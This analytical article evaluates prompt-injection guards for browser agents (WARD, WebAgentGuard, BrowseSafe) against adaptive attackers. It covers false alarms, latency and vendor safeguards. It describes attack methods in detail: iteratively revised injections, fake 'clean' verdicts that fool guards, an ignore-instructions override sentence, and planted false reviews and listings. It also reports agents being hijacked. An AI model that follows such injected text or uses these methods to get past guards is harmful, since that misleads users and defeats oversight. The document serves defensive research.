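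The production injections also have dates, so a developer could train a guard on attacks from 2025 and test it on attacks from 2026. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of test but report no results from one. They also don't describe their own test set as separated from the training data by date, website or attack type, so some test injections may closely resemble training examples. The team had recorded 481 combinations of attack type, placement and goal by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026, so a guard in use would have to handle combinations that were not in its training data.

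### Revising an attack until it works

BrowseSafe-Adapt tests agents against an attacker that improves these injections. It places the original injection on a page and runs an agent on the user's task in a closed test environment. If the attack fails, one model analyses the failure and another revises the injection's wording, format or placement. The environment then resets and the agent runs again, for up to 64 attempts. Chen and colleagues ran this test on 1,024 tasks for each of seven agents. The table gives the attack success rate for five of those agents.

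| Agent's model | Original injection | After revision | After revision, goals that change files, messages or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The original injections rarely worked, but revised versions succeeded on up to 95.41% of tasks. Some of the increase comes from having 64 attempts instead of one. If each replay of an original injection had an independent 0.59% chance of success against Kimi K2, 64 replays would succeed on about 32% of tasks, so revision must account for much of the remaining difference. Most real attackers would get less feedback than BrowseSafe-Adapt, which can examine the agent's answers and actions after every attempt.

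These rates are for agents without a guard. Adding BrowseSafe-Guard to an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reduced the rate only from 93.55% to 84.18%. A guard's F1 on recorded injections therefore applies to attackers who reuse old text. An attacker who revises the text produces a new style each time, which the guard's training data can't include in advance.

### False content without a command

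Cao and colleagues publish examples of attacks that can still get past WARD, all produced by an attacker that revises its text after each failure. Other deceptive content is hard even to label. Suppose the maker of the £90 kettle adds a box of "independent noise tests" to the product page, with invented figures that make its kettle appear the quietest on sale. The box contains no command and doesn't mention an AI system. An agent looking for a quiet kettle might reason correctly from the false figures and choose this one.

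Whether the box is a prompt injection depends on the definition. In BrowseSafe-Adapt, a model checks whether each revised attack directs the agent's behaviour and, separately, whether it invents or changes facts that the user's task depends on. Only text that directs behaviour is a valid injection, so the noise tests would not count. WAInjectBench, however, includes malicious text without explicit instructions, so a detector that let a similar box through there could be recorded as missing an attack. WARD's definition is harder to apply because the box keeps the agent on the user's task but makes it do the task badly, and one of the attack goals in WARD's training data is to make the agent worse at its task.

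A useful test may be whether the text would also deceive a careful person. A review addressed to shopping assistants works only on agents, but false noise-test results for a kettle could mislead any shopper, as false advertising does. A guard such as WARD receives the page and the user's instruction, and neither shows whether the kettle was ever tested. If its developers trained it to flag the invented figures, it would probably also flag honest test results, because the two can look identical on the page.

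## What happens when an attacker targets the guard itself?

A guard reads the same page as the agent, so the author of the kettle review can address both. One sentence might tell shopping assistants to buy the £90 kettle, and another might be written to make the guard label the page clean. Content aimed at the guard's decision is called a guard-targeted injection. An attacker can also keep rewording the ordinary injection, without mentioning the guard, until the guard misses it.

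### Two tests of WebAgentGuard

Chen and colleagues tested WebAgentGuard with a simple injection, a sentence telling the guard to ignore its earlier instructions and label the page clean. They placed it at the start or end of the HTML on attacked pages from EIA and VPI-Bench. Recall rose in seven of the eight combinations of model size, benchmark and position, reaching 100% for both models on VPI-Bench. It fell only for the larger model on EIA with the sentence at the end, from 93.7% to 90.2%, which means the guard missed about 50 more pages.

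WebAgentGuard's training probably explains the rise. Its positive examples were pages with an instruction that didn't belong there. The extra sentence made attacks easier to detect because a blunt order to ignore instructions fits that description better than most attacks do.

Cao and colleagues instead used a fake verdict, which imitates the guard's finished answer with a short analysis and a label marking the page as clean, but gives no instructions. Their early experiments suggested that such text is harder for guards to detect than an explicit instruction. They wrote one version in WebAgentGuard's output format and another in WARD's, then added the text to attacked pages from five test sets, in the HTML, the screenshot or both.

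WebAgentGuard's recall fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model size, test set and location. The table shows some of the results for the smaller WebAgentGuard model and for the larger WARD model before any training on guard-targeted text.

| Guard and benchmark | No fake verdict | In HTML | In screenshot | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard-4B, PopUp | 37.55% | 7.08% | 11.86% | 2.50% |
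| WebAgentGuard-4B, EIA | 95.47% | 46.75% | 90.66% | 57.50% |
| WebAgentGuard-4B, VPI-Bench | 89.54% | 48.69% | 79.41% | 47.06% |
| WARD-2B, PopUp | 99.96% | 93.62% | 72.63% | 28.45% |
| WARD-2B, EIA | 100% | 40.38% | 99.43% | 25.81% |
| WARD-2B, VPI-Bench | 100% | 51.31% | 46.41% | 17.32% |

On PopUp, the number of attacks WebAgentGuard-4B caught fell from 1,007 of 2,682 to 67. On VPI-Bench, the same model caught every attack with the override sentence but fewer than half of those with a fake verdict in both places. A guard's resistance to one text that targets it is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

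WARD's large and varied training set didn't protect it either. After training on WARD-Base, the 2-billion-parameter model caught all 306 attacks in VPI-Bench, but only 53 of them once a fake verdict appeared in both the HTML and the screenshot.

A fake verdict may work because a language model's output depends on everything in its input, so the guard can copy a completed answer in the right format. The guard may also treat the verdict as a correct answer supplied by the developer. The experiments don't separate these explanations. The fake verdict did more damage in the HTML than in the screenshot for both sizes of WebAgentGuard and on all five test sets, perhaps because the guard receives HTML as text but has to read a screenshot's words from an image.

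The attacker has to know the guard's output format, which is easy to find for WARD and WebAgentGuard because their code is public. A guard that outputs only a score gives the attacker no written answer to imitate, although other wording might still influence it. Cao and colleagues didn't include such a guard in this test.

### Fine-tuning on guard-targeted text

Cao and colleagues built a second training set to address this weakness, WARD-PIG, where PIG stands for "prompt injection on guard". They took 10,500 malicious pages from WARD-Base and added guard-targeted text to the part of each page that already held the attack. The text came from nine short passages, most of which declare the page safe as if reporting a correct label or the result of a security check. They also included 10,500 benign pages so that the guard would keep allowing ordinary content.

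Gemini 3 Flash wrote the reasoning traces, as it had for WARD-Base, but this time it was given a hint that text aimed at the guard might be present. WARD was then trained on the new set for one pass. Afterwards, both sizes of WARD caught every attack in all 15 combinations of test set and location.

This result shows some transfer, because the training passages are plain sentences and the test text imitates structured output. The two are still fairly similar, since both give the guard a verdict that the page is clean, and two of the nine training passages open with almost the same words as the test text. Text written to influence the guard without stating a verdict would be a harder test.

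WARD can also reach perfect recall without finding the original attack on every page. After training on WARD-PIG, the smaller model missed 10 of the 1,500 attacks in WARD-Test when the pages had no guard-targeted text, and none when the fake verdict was added. The fake verdict must have helped the guard flag those 10 pages, much as the override sentence had helped WebAgentGuard.

A guard trained on WARD-PIG can learn the shortcut of flagging any page whose text includes a verdict on the page, because guard-targeted text appears only in the dataset's malicious half. WARD-Base put harmless popups on benign pages so that a popup alone would not reveal the label, but WARD-PIG has no equivalent.

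That rule is sensible for most websites, since a shop has no honest reason to tell a guard that its pages are safe. But a security article might quote a fake verdict, and a guard's documentation might show sample output. None of the published tests put guard-targeted text on otherwise clean pages, so WARD's false positive rate on such pages is unknown.

### Training in rounds against an attacker

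WARD-PIG is a fixed set of examples, but a real attacker can change the text after each failed attempt. Cao and colleagues therefore added a third stage, Adaptive Adversarial Attack Training (A3T), in which an attacker model writes new attacks against the current version of the guard.

The attacker, Gemini 3 Flash, receives a page from WARD-Seed, the user's instruction, an attack goal and the part of the page where the attack should go. It writes the attack text, and a validator, also Gemini 3 Flash, checks that the text serves the goal and appears in the right place. The validator also rates from 1 to 4 how likely the text is to divert an agent, and rejects text that is too weak. Without this rating, the attacker could succeed by writing a harmless notice, and training would then penalize the guard for correctly letting it through.

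The guard judges each text that the validator accepts. If the guard labels the page benign, the attack has succeeded and joins the training data. If not, the attacker can try again, up to five times per page. It keeps a record of earlier attempts on that page and of what worked elsewhere on the same site, and it can use the guard's reasoning to see how an attack was detected. This continues until the attacker has ten successes for each site.

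The guard then trains on these successes, along with benign pages from the same sites, using GRPO with six answers per page. An answer earns 1 if its label and location are both right, 0.5 if only the label is right and 0 otherwise.

Whether training makes a half-correct answer more likely depends on the other five answers. Suppose one answer is fully correct, one has the right label but the wrong location, and four have the wrong label. The mean reward is 0.25, so the half-correct answer has a positive advantage of about 0.65 and becomes more likely. If the other five answers are all fully correct, the mean is about 0.92, so the half-correct answer has an advantage of about −2.24 and becomes less likely. The reward therefore trains the guard to get the label right first and the location right later.

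Cao and colleagues ran three rounds, each with a different part of WARD-Seed. In each new round, the attacker faced the updated guard, so it had to find texts that the guard had not yet learned to catch.

### Results against the same attacker

Cao and colleagues tested the finished guard by running the same attack process on sites from WARD-Test, with ten tries per page instead of five. The table shows the share of pages on which the attacker succeeded at least once.

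| Guard | Before A3T | After A3T |
|---|---|---|
| WARD, 0.8B | 28.75% | 5.62% |
| WARD, 2B | 21.88% | 3.12% |

These percentages fit a test of 160 pages, which would mean that successes fell from 46 to 9 for the smaller model and from 35 to 5 for the larger one. Both drops are too large to be chance, but the remaining rates are imprecise. With 9 successes in 160, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. The difference between the two finished models could easily be noise.

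Before A3T, WARD caught at least 99% of the attacks in every ordinary test set and all of the attacks that came with a fake verdict. The adaptive attacker still beat it on more than a fifth of the pages, so the earlier scores were a poor indicator of this weakness.

The attacker also had only ten tries. Its success rate was close to zero within five tries and higher within ten. If each set of ten tries had the same independent chance of success, 64 tries would beat the smaller model on about 31% of pages and the larger one on about 18%. The real figures could be lower if some pages are hard to attack, or higher because the attacker learns from its failures. BrowseSafe-Adapt, the attacker that Chen and colleagues built for BrowseSafe++, gets 64 tries, but it revises its text using the agent's responses instead of the guard's.

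The A3T test counts an attack as successful when the validator accepts it and the guard misses it. No agent reads the page, so some of these attacks might fail against a real agent. The validator might also reject text that would have worked on one.

### What training and testing with one attacker can show

Gemini 3 Flash was the attacker in both training and testing, within the same framework. Cao and colleagues argue that the test is still out-of-distribution because the sites are new and the attacker writes each text to suit the page. This is a good answer to the worry that WARD memorized its training attacks, and the test shows that what WARD learned on one set of sites transfers to others.

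The test is weaker evidence of how WARD would handle a different attacker. Cao and colleagues instruct their attacker, Gemini, to avoid open commands and to make the text look like a natural part of the page. WARD may have learned to recognize how Gemini carries out those instructions. Any attack that Gemini rarely writes, or wrongly rejects as too weak, would be missing from both the training and the test.

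Static tests can mislead even more. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most had rates near zero in their original evaluations. They argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize, and that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when it optimizes new attacks during training. A3T does this in rounds. But Nasr and colleagues add that the resulting robustness covers only the kinds of attack used in training.

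DataSentinel's developers trained it against an optimizing attacker and reported that it missed few attacks. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a different attacker, which bypassed DataSentinel in every case. In their published example, the attacker's text redefines the user's task instead of openly replacing it.

More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. Resisting an automated attacker is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a robust guard. Both of WARD's adaptive tests used automated attackers.

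### An attacker from another team

For the other adaptive test, Cao and colleagues used *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for comparing defences. Its tasks include answering questions, summarizing documents and completing code. The injected goals include adding phishing links, promoting products and falsely claiming that a service has failed. Cao and colleagues gave WARD the text of each task in place of HTML, and no screenshot.

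The platform's attacker rewrites an injection using ten strategies, such as presenting it as a system update. If none of the first versions works, it revises them, making the text subtler if the defence detected it and more forceful if the model didn't follow it. With the settings Cao and colleagues report, this allows up to about 100 versions per task, compared with ten tries in the A3T test.

| Defence | Average attack success |
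|---|---|
| WARD, 2B | 3.08% |
| WARD, 0.8B | 3.23% |
| DataSentinel | 45.71% |
| Prompt Guard | 92.14% |
| PromptArmor | 92.21% |

This is better evidence of robustness than the A3T test, since another team designed the attack and Cao and colleagues name GPT-5.1 as the model that wrote it. The tasks are also very different from WARD's training data. However, Cao and colleagues tested only the finished guard, so the result doesn't show how much A3T contributed.

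WARD and the other three defences may not have faced the same attacker. On all 13 datasets, the figures for the other three match those of Geng and colleagues, who used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, as their attacker. Cao and colleagues may have reused these figures and run GPT-5.1 only against WARD. If so, WARD probably faced the more capable attacker, which would make its lead more impressive, unless GPT-5.1 refused to write some of the attacks.

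### Low attack success and over-flagging

Cao and colleagues report only the attack success rate on PIArena. When a detector such as WARD flags a text, the platform returns a fixed rejection message and the attack fails, so a detector that flagged every text would get the best possible score, 0%.

Geng and colleagues found that Attention Tracker, which looks for injections in a model's attention weights, held the adaptive attacker to a success rate of about 1%, but it came close to flagging everything. With no attack present, it rejected so many clean texts that the average score on the users' tasks was 15%, compared with 74% without a defence. DataSentinel had the same problem on a task of finding a passage in a long text. Attack success there was 0%, but the score on clean versions of the task fell from 100% to 8%.

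The method in *PromptArmor* deletes suspect text instead of rejecting the whole input, so it can't earn credit in the same way by rejecting everything. Its average score on clean tasks was 74%, the same as with no defence. PromptArmor was easy to attack but did little harm on clean tasks, and WARD's published results cover only vulnerability to attack.

WARD's other results make blanket flagging unlikely on web pages. The smaller model flagged 14 of the 1,500 benign pages in WARD-Test and the larger one flagged 19, even though many of the 1,500 contain harmless inserted text. But a research paper or a block of code with no screenshot is much less like WARD's training data, and DataSentinel's results show that false alarms can rise sharply on a new kind of text. PIArena includes clean versions of all its tasks, so Cao and colleagues could settle the question by running WARD on them.

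### Attacks that look like help

When commands no longer get past WARD, an adaptive attacker can plant false information instead. Cao and colleagues describe a failure in which a user wants the first ten used city bikes in Berlin under €200. The attacker adds a search-summary box to the marketplace page, listing ten invented bikes in the format the user requested. WARD labels the page benign, even though an agent could copy the invented listings into its answer without searching.

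A guard strict enough to catch this box would probably also flag honest content, as with the invented noise tests for the kettle. Training against more such attacks might therefore increase false alarms as well as recall.

Geng and colleagues tested a similar attack by adding false information to documents that a model used to answer questions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence, 82% against PromptArmor, 74% against Prompt Guard and 44% against DataSentinel. Attention Tracker reduced the rate to 1%, but it scored zero on the clean questions. WARD's 3% comes from attacks that try to make the model do something other than the user's task. Cao and colleagues report no PIArena result for false information that seems to help with that task.

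## What does a guard cost in use, and how do browser agents deploy one?

Nearly all the pages an agent reads contain no attack, so most of the delay and disruption a guard causes happens on those pages. False alarms interrupt tasks that were going well, and every check takes time even when the verdict is right.

### False alarms on WebArena

Cao and colleagues ran guards beside agents on WebArena's ordinary tasks. They assumed every page was clean, so they counted every flag as a false alarm. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the agent completed each task with and without the guard.

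| Agent's model | Guard | Clean steps flagged | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebAgentGuard-8B | 13.12% | 7.88% |
| | WebAgentGuard-4B | 7.17% | 5.91% |
| | WARD-2B | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebAgentGuard-8B | 11.55% | 9.76% |
| | WebAgentGuard-4B | 5.27% | 6.51% |
| | WARD-2B | 0.22% | 0.38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | WebAgentGuard-8B | 13.62% | 11.47% |
| | WebAgentGuard-4B | 5.05% | 9.00% |
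| | WARD-2B | 0.24% | 0.37% |

The GPT-4o agent took 7,605 steps on 802 tasks, or about 9.5 steps per task. If each step has the same chance $p$ of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

By this calculation, WebAgentGuard-8B would interrupt about 74% of tasks (1 − 0.8688^9.5), and WARD-2B about 2%.

WebAgentGuard-8B's reported loss is much lower, at 7.88%, mainly because a false alarm counts as a loss only if the agent would otherwise have completed the task. The loss also appears to be a share of all tasks, including those the agent fails on its own. The percentage corresponds to 64 of the 812 tasks in the full WebArena suite, although Cao and colleagues report 802 tasks.

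The published results don't include the GPT-4o agent's success rate without a guard. If WebAgentGuard-8B interrupted 74% of the tasks that the agent would have completed, a loss of 7.88 percentage points would mean that the agent completed only about 11% of tasks without a guard. The rate could be higher, because 74% is probably too high for those tasks. False alarms tend to cluster, since an agent may return several times to the same misjudged page. Successful tasks may be shorter, which gives the guard fewer chances to interrupt them.

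The number of tasks lost to a guard depends on the agent it protects. The smaller WebAgentGuard flagged fewer clean steps with Gemini 3 Flash than with GPT-4o but caused more tasks to be lost, as one would expect if Gemini completed more tasks to begin with. A loss measured with a weak agent therefore understates the loss the same guard would cause with a strong one. If an agent could complete 80% of tasks, and false alarms ended 74% of those, the loss would be 59% of all tasks.

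The agent also affects the false positive rate because it chooses which pages to visit. On the Reddit copy, WebAgentGuard-8B flagged 19.55% of the GPT-4o agent's steps, 24.51% of the Claude agent's and 28.32% of the Gemini agent's. A developer should therefore measure the false positive rate with the agent that the guard will protect.

WARD-2B's results are less uncertain because it flagged only about 19 steps in total alongside GPT-4o, so it interrupted at most about 19 tasks. The reported loss corresponds to two tasks, both on the Reddit copy, so two mistakes by the GPT-4o judge could double or eliminate it.

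### What user confirmation recovers

A false alarm doesn't have to end the task if the user can overrule it. Chen and colleagues tested this with WebAgentGuard-8B on WebArena's shopping and map sites. When the guard flagged a harmless page for the first time, the user confirmed that it was harmless, and the agent continued.

They report that confirmation recovers part of the lost performance and that the guard then does not substantially reduce the agent's success. They chart the results but give no figures for the recovery in the text. The guard's effect was larger on the shopping site, which they attribute to longer tasks whose steps depend more on one another.

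The choice of sites favours the guard, because WebAgentGuard-8B raised fewer false alarms on these two sites than on the GitLab and Reddit copies in the tests by Cao and colleagues with the GPT-4o agent. Every page was also clean, so a user who approved everything without reading would have scored perfectly. That user would also have let a real attack through. The test shows that a task can recover from a false alarm, but it gives little evidence of whether people can recognize one.

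WebAgentGuard-8B raised about 1,000 false alarms when run alongside the GPT-4o agent, so a user who had to answer each one would face about five questions for every four tasks. With WARD-2B, the user would face about one for every 43 tasks. Asking only once per page would reduce the number of questions from WebAgentGuard-8B, but the developer has to decide what an approval covers. If one approval turned off the guard's warnings for the rest of the task, a user who approved a harmless page after a false alarm would be unprotected on later pages. Limiting the approval to the content the user saw would be safer.

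An agent can also ask its user about actions instead of pages. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes this approach in Claude Duet, an agent that works in a cloud browser while its user is away. Duet asks for approval before it makes payments, deletes information or sends potentially sensitive messages. The request shows the proposed action, its destination and its content.

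This works well in the kettle case, because a user asked to approve a £90 payment can compare it with the £40 limit without knowing anything about prompt injection.

Approvals still depend on the user's attention, and Anthropic acknowledges that "too many requests teach people to tap through them". Duet therefore blocks some actions, such as moving money between bank accounts, even if the user approves. These requests also disrupt an agent more when it works in the background, because a false alarm could halt the task until the user returns.

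### When a guard delays the agent

Cao and colleagues also timed agents and guards on WebArena. They ran the guards on a single Nvidia H200 data-centre graphics processor, one page at a time.

| Model | Role | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Agent | 11.99 s |
| GPT-4o | Agent | 4.84 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Agent | 3.64 s |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | Guard | 10.03 s |
| WebAgentGuard-4B | Guard | 8.81 s |
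| WARD-2B | Guard | 2.37 s |
| WARD-0.8B | Guard | 2.24 s |

If the guard and the agent start together, and the browser waits for both before acting, the guard adds a delay of

$$d = \max(0,\ T_{\text{guard}} - T_{\text{agent}})$$

Based on these averages, WebAgentGuard-8B adds no delay when it runs alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alongside GPT-4o, it adds about 5.2 seconds per step, or 49 seconds over a typical task. WARD-2B finishes before all three agents, but only 1.3 seconds before Gemini 3 Flash.

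A guard that is faster than the agent on average can still cause delays on steps where the page is long and the agent decides quickly. The agents' times also include waiting for a commercial service to respond, while the guards ran on the researchers' own processor. A browser company that hosted its guard remotely would add network time, and a guard on the user's laptop would probably run much more slowly.

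Chen and colleagues report much shorter times for their own guards, 3.24 seconds for WebAgentGuard-8B and 2.15 seconds for the smaller version. Their agents took 5.43 to 7.74 seconds, so they conclude that the guard doesn't slow the agent down. They also used an H200, but ran the guard with vLLM, software that can process many pages together. If they divided the total time by the number of pages, the result would be an average across pages processed together, and a single verdict could take longer. This might explain the threefold gap, but the published details aren't enough to confirm it.

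WebAgentGuard-8B took about four times as long as WARD-2B, mainly because its reasoning was longer. It wrote 418 tokens per page, while WARD-2B wrote 128. Their speeds were closer, at 42 and 54 tokens per second, including the time to read the page. Reducing WARD from 2 billion parameters to 0.8 billion saved only 0.13 seconds, so shortening a guard's reasoning would probably speed it up more than shrinking the model.

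Some checks can't run in parallel with the agent. Chrome's User Alignment Critic judges the agent's proposed action, so it can't start until the agent proposes one. PromptArmor deletes suspect text before the agent reads the page, so the agent has to wait for it to finish. These checks add their full running time to every step that uses them.

Running the guard in parallel also doesn't reduce the computation it needs. At 2.37 seconds per page, an H200 checking one page at a time could handle about 1,500 steps per hour, or 160 tasks of typical length. Processing pages in batches would raise that number, but some users might wait longer for a verdict.

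### Anthropic's safeguards in the browser

Anthropic has published tests of its browser agents with and without safeguards. Around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared the safeguards from the first preview of its Chrome extension with an improved set. The attacker combined injection techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the success rate among attacks that the model encountered.

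| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards did little to reduce attack success, especially for Opus 4.5. The improved ones reduced it by at least 80% for every model. Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards was harder to attack than Opus 4.5 with none, so better safeguards helped more than a better model did.

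The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5, a later model, had an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios with two added layers of defence, and 3.7% without them. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 confirms both figures. The tests ran in Claude Cowork, a product that can control a browser, in environments kept out of the model's training. They used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario.

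| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The 3.7% is a share of attempts. Without safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%. With safeguards, no attempt succeeded, but because only 129 scenarios were tested, the true rate across similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. These results don't show how much legitimate work the safeguards blocked.

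Auto mode combines two safeguards. Injection probes inspect incoming material such as web pages, much as a guard does, and a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both, so the 0% can't be attributed to the probes alone. Every instance of Cowork uses the probes, so the condition without safeguards existed only for the test.

Anthropic does report results for the probes alone in two other settings. In both, the attacker was Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that revises its attacks. It had 200 attempts per scenario.

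| Setting and model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, probes only | Scenarios breached, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 and 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 and 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |

The probes prevented about 70% of the successful attempts in coding. In computer use, which is closer to a web agent's work, they prevented 28% for Opus 4.8 and didn't reduce the number of scenarios that the attacker eventually breached. Safeguards also had limited effect for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that with 200 attempts in a graphical interface, the chance of a breach was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

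The much larger reduction in the browser test may therefore be due in large part to the action classifier, although the attacks and the number of attempts also differed. In its account of these tests, Anthropic explains what the probes inspect but not how it trained them, so outside developers can learn from the results but can't reproduce the detector.

### Google, Perplexity and OpenAI

Google uses a similar combination in Chrome, where a classifier inspects pages for injections and the critic checks proposed actions. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the Chrome team tests auto browse, the browser's agent, on thousands of simulated websites. When the agent goes to a real address, such as YouTube's, a hidden proxy supplies a generated copy of the site. This makes it harder for the agent to detect the test and behave differently.

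The team controls every page, so it can plant injections in text, images or screen-reader labels at any step of a task. This could expose detectors that miss attacks in unfamiliar parts of a page, as BrowseSafe's often did, and agents that act on an injection several pages after reading it. The most useful results would be the attack success rate with the classifier on and off, and the number of legitimate tasks the classifier stopped.

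Perplexity's researchers have disclosed much more about training. *BrowseSafe* and *BrowseSafe++* describe both the data and the detectors trained on it. When the newer detector ran alongside a live agent, however, it lowered the success rate of revised attacks only from about 94% to 84%.

That is far worse than auto mode's result, but the attacker had many more attempts, and the detector had no separate action classifier behind it. Published success rates for deployed guards are hard to compare unless the attackers have similar opportunities.

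OpenAI, which also makes a browser agent, acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. That is a good reason for a browser maker to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

### What a guard adds to a resistant agent

Newer agents are often much harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on a single attempt and 33.6% within ten. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports rates of 0.2% for a single attempt against Opus 5 and 2.0% within 15. The rate for Opus 4.8 on that benchmark was 5.5% within 15 attempts. Because the two benchmarks differ, comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 5 gives only a rough measure of the improvement.

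The trend has continued since Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the document, but warns that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Smaller models have improved too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) says that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when controlling a graphical interface.

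As agents get better at resisting injections, a guard prevents fewer hijackings but raises just as many false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 pages with 10 injections, a guard with 98% recall and a 0.25% false positive rate raises about 250 false alarms. If the agent follows 31.5% of injections, as Opus 4.8 did in the browser test, the guard prevents about three hijackings, or one for every 80 false alarms. If the agent follows 0.93%, as Sonnet 5 did, the guard prevents one hijacking for every 2,700 false alarms.

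This calculation assumes that the guard catches attacks that would fool the agent as often as it catches those that wouldn't. But an injection subtle enough to fool a resistant agent may also be harder for the guard to recognize, so the guard could help even less. Anthropic designed auto mode's two layers to fail independently by having one inspect incoming material and the other inspect outgoing actions. This is a sensible way to reduce shared mistakes, but the published totals don't show how often both layers miss the same attack.

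A guard is still worth considering because a newer or more capable model isn't always more resistant to injection. Mythos 5 followed almost a third of the injection attempts in the browser test, while Sonnet 5 followed fewer than one in a hundred. With auto mode, the difference between them disappeared. Models from other companies also vary. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, a variant of the same model. A developer who switches models to save money could lose much of the agent's resistance without noticing, and a separate guard would provide some protection.

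Instead of stopping the agent on the kettle page, a browser could also record the guard's alarm and require approval only if the agent later tried to pay. Most false alarms would then cause no interruption, because many tasks never reach a payment or another risky action. The alarm would still apply at the checkout, where the page is clean but the agent may still be following the review. This wouldn't help a user who only wanted a recommendation, since the agent can give a biased answer without taking any risky action.
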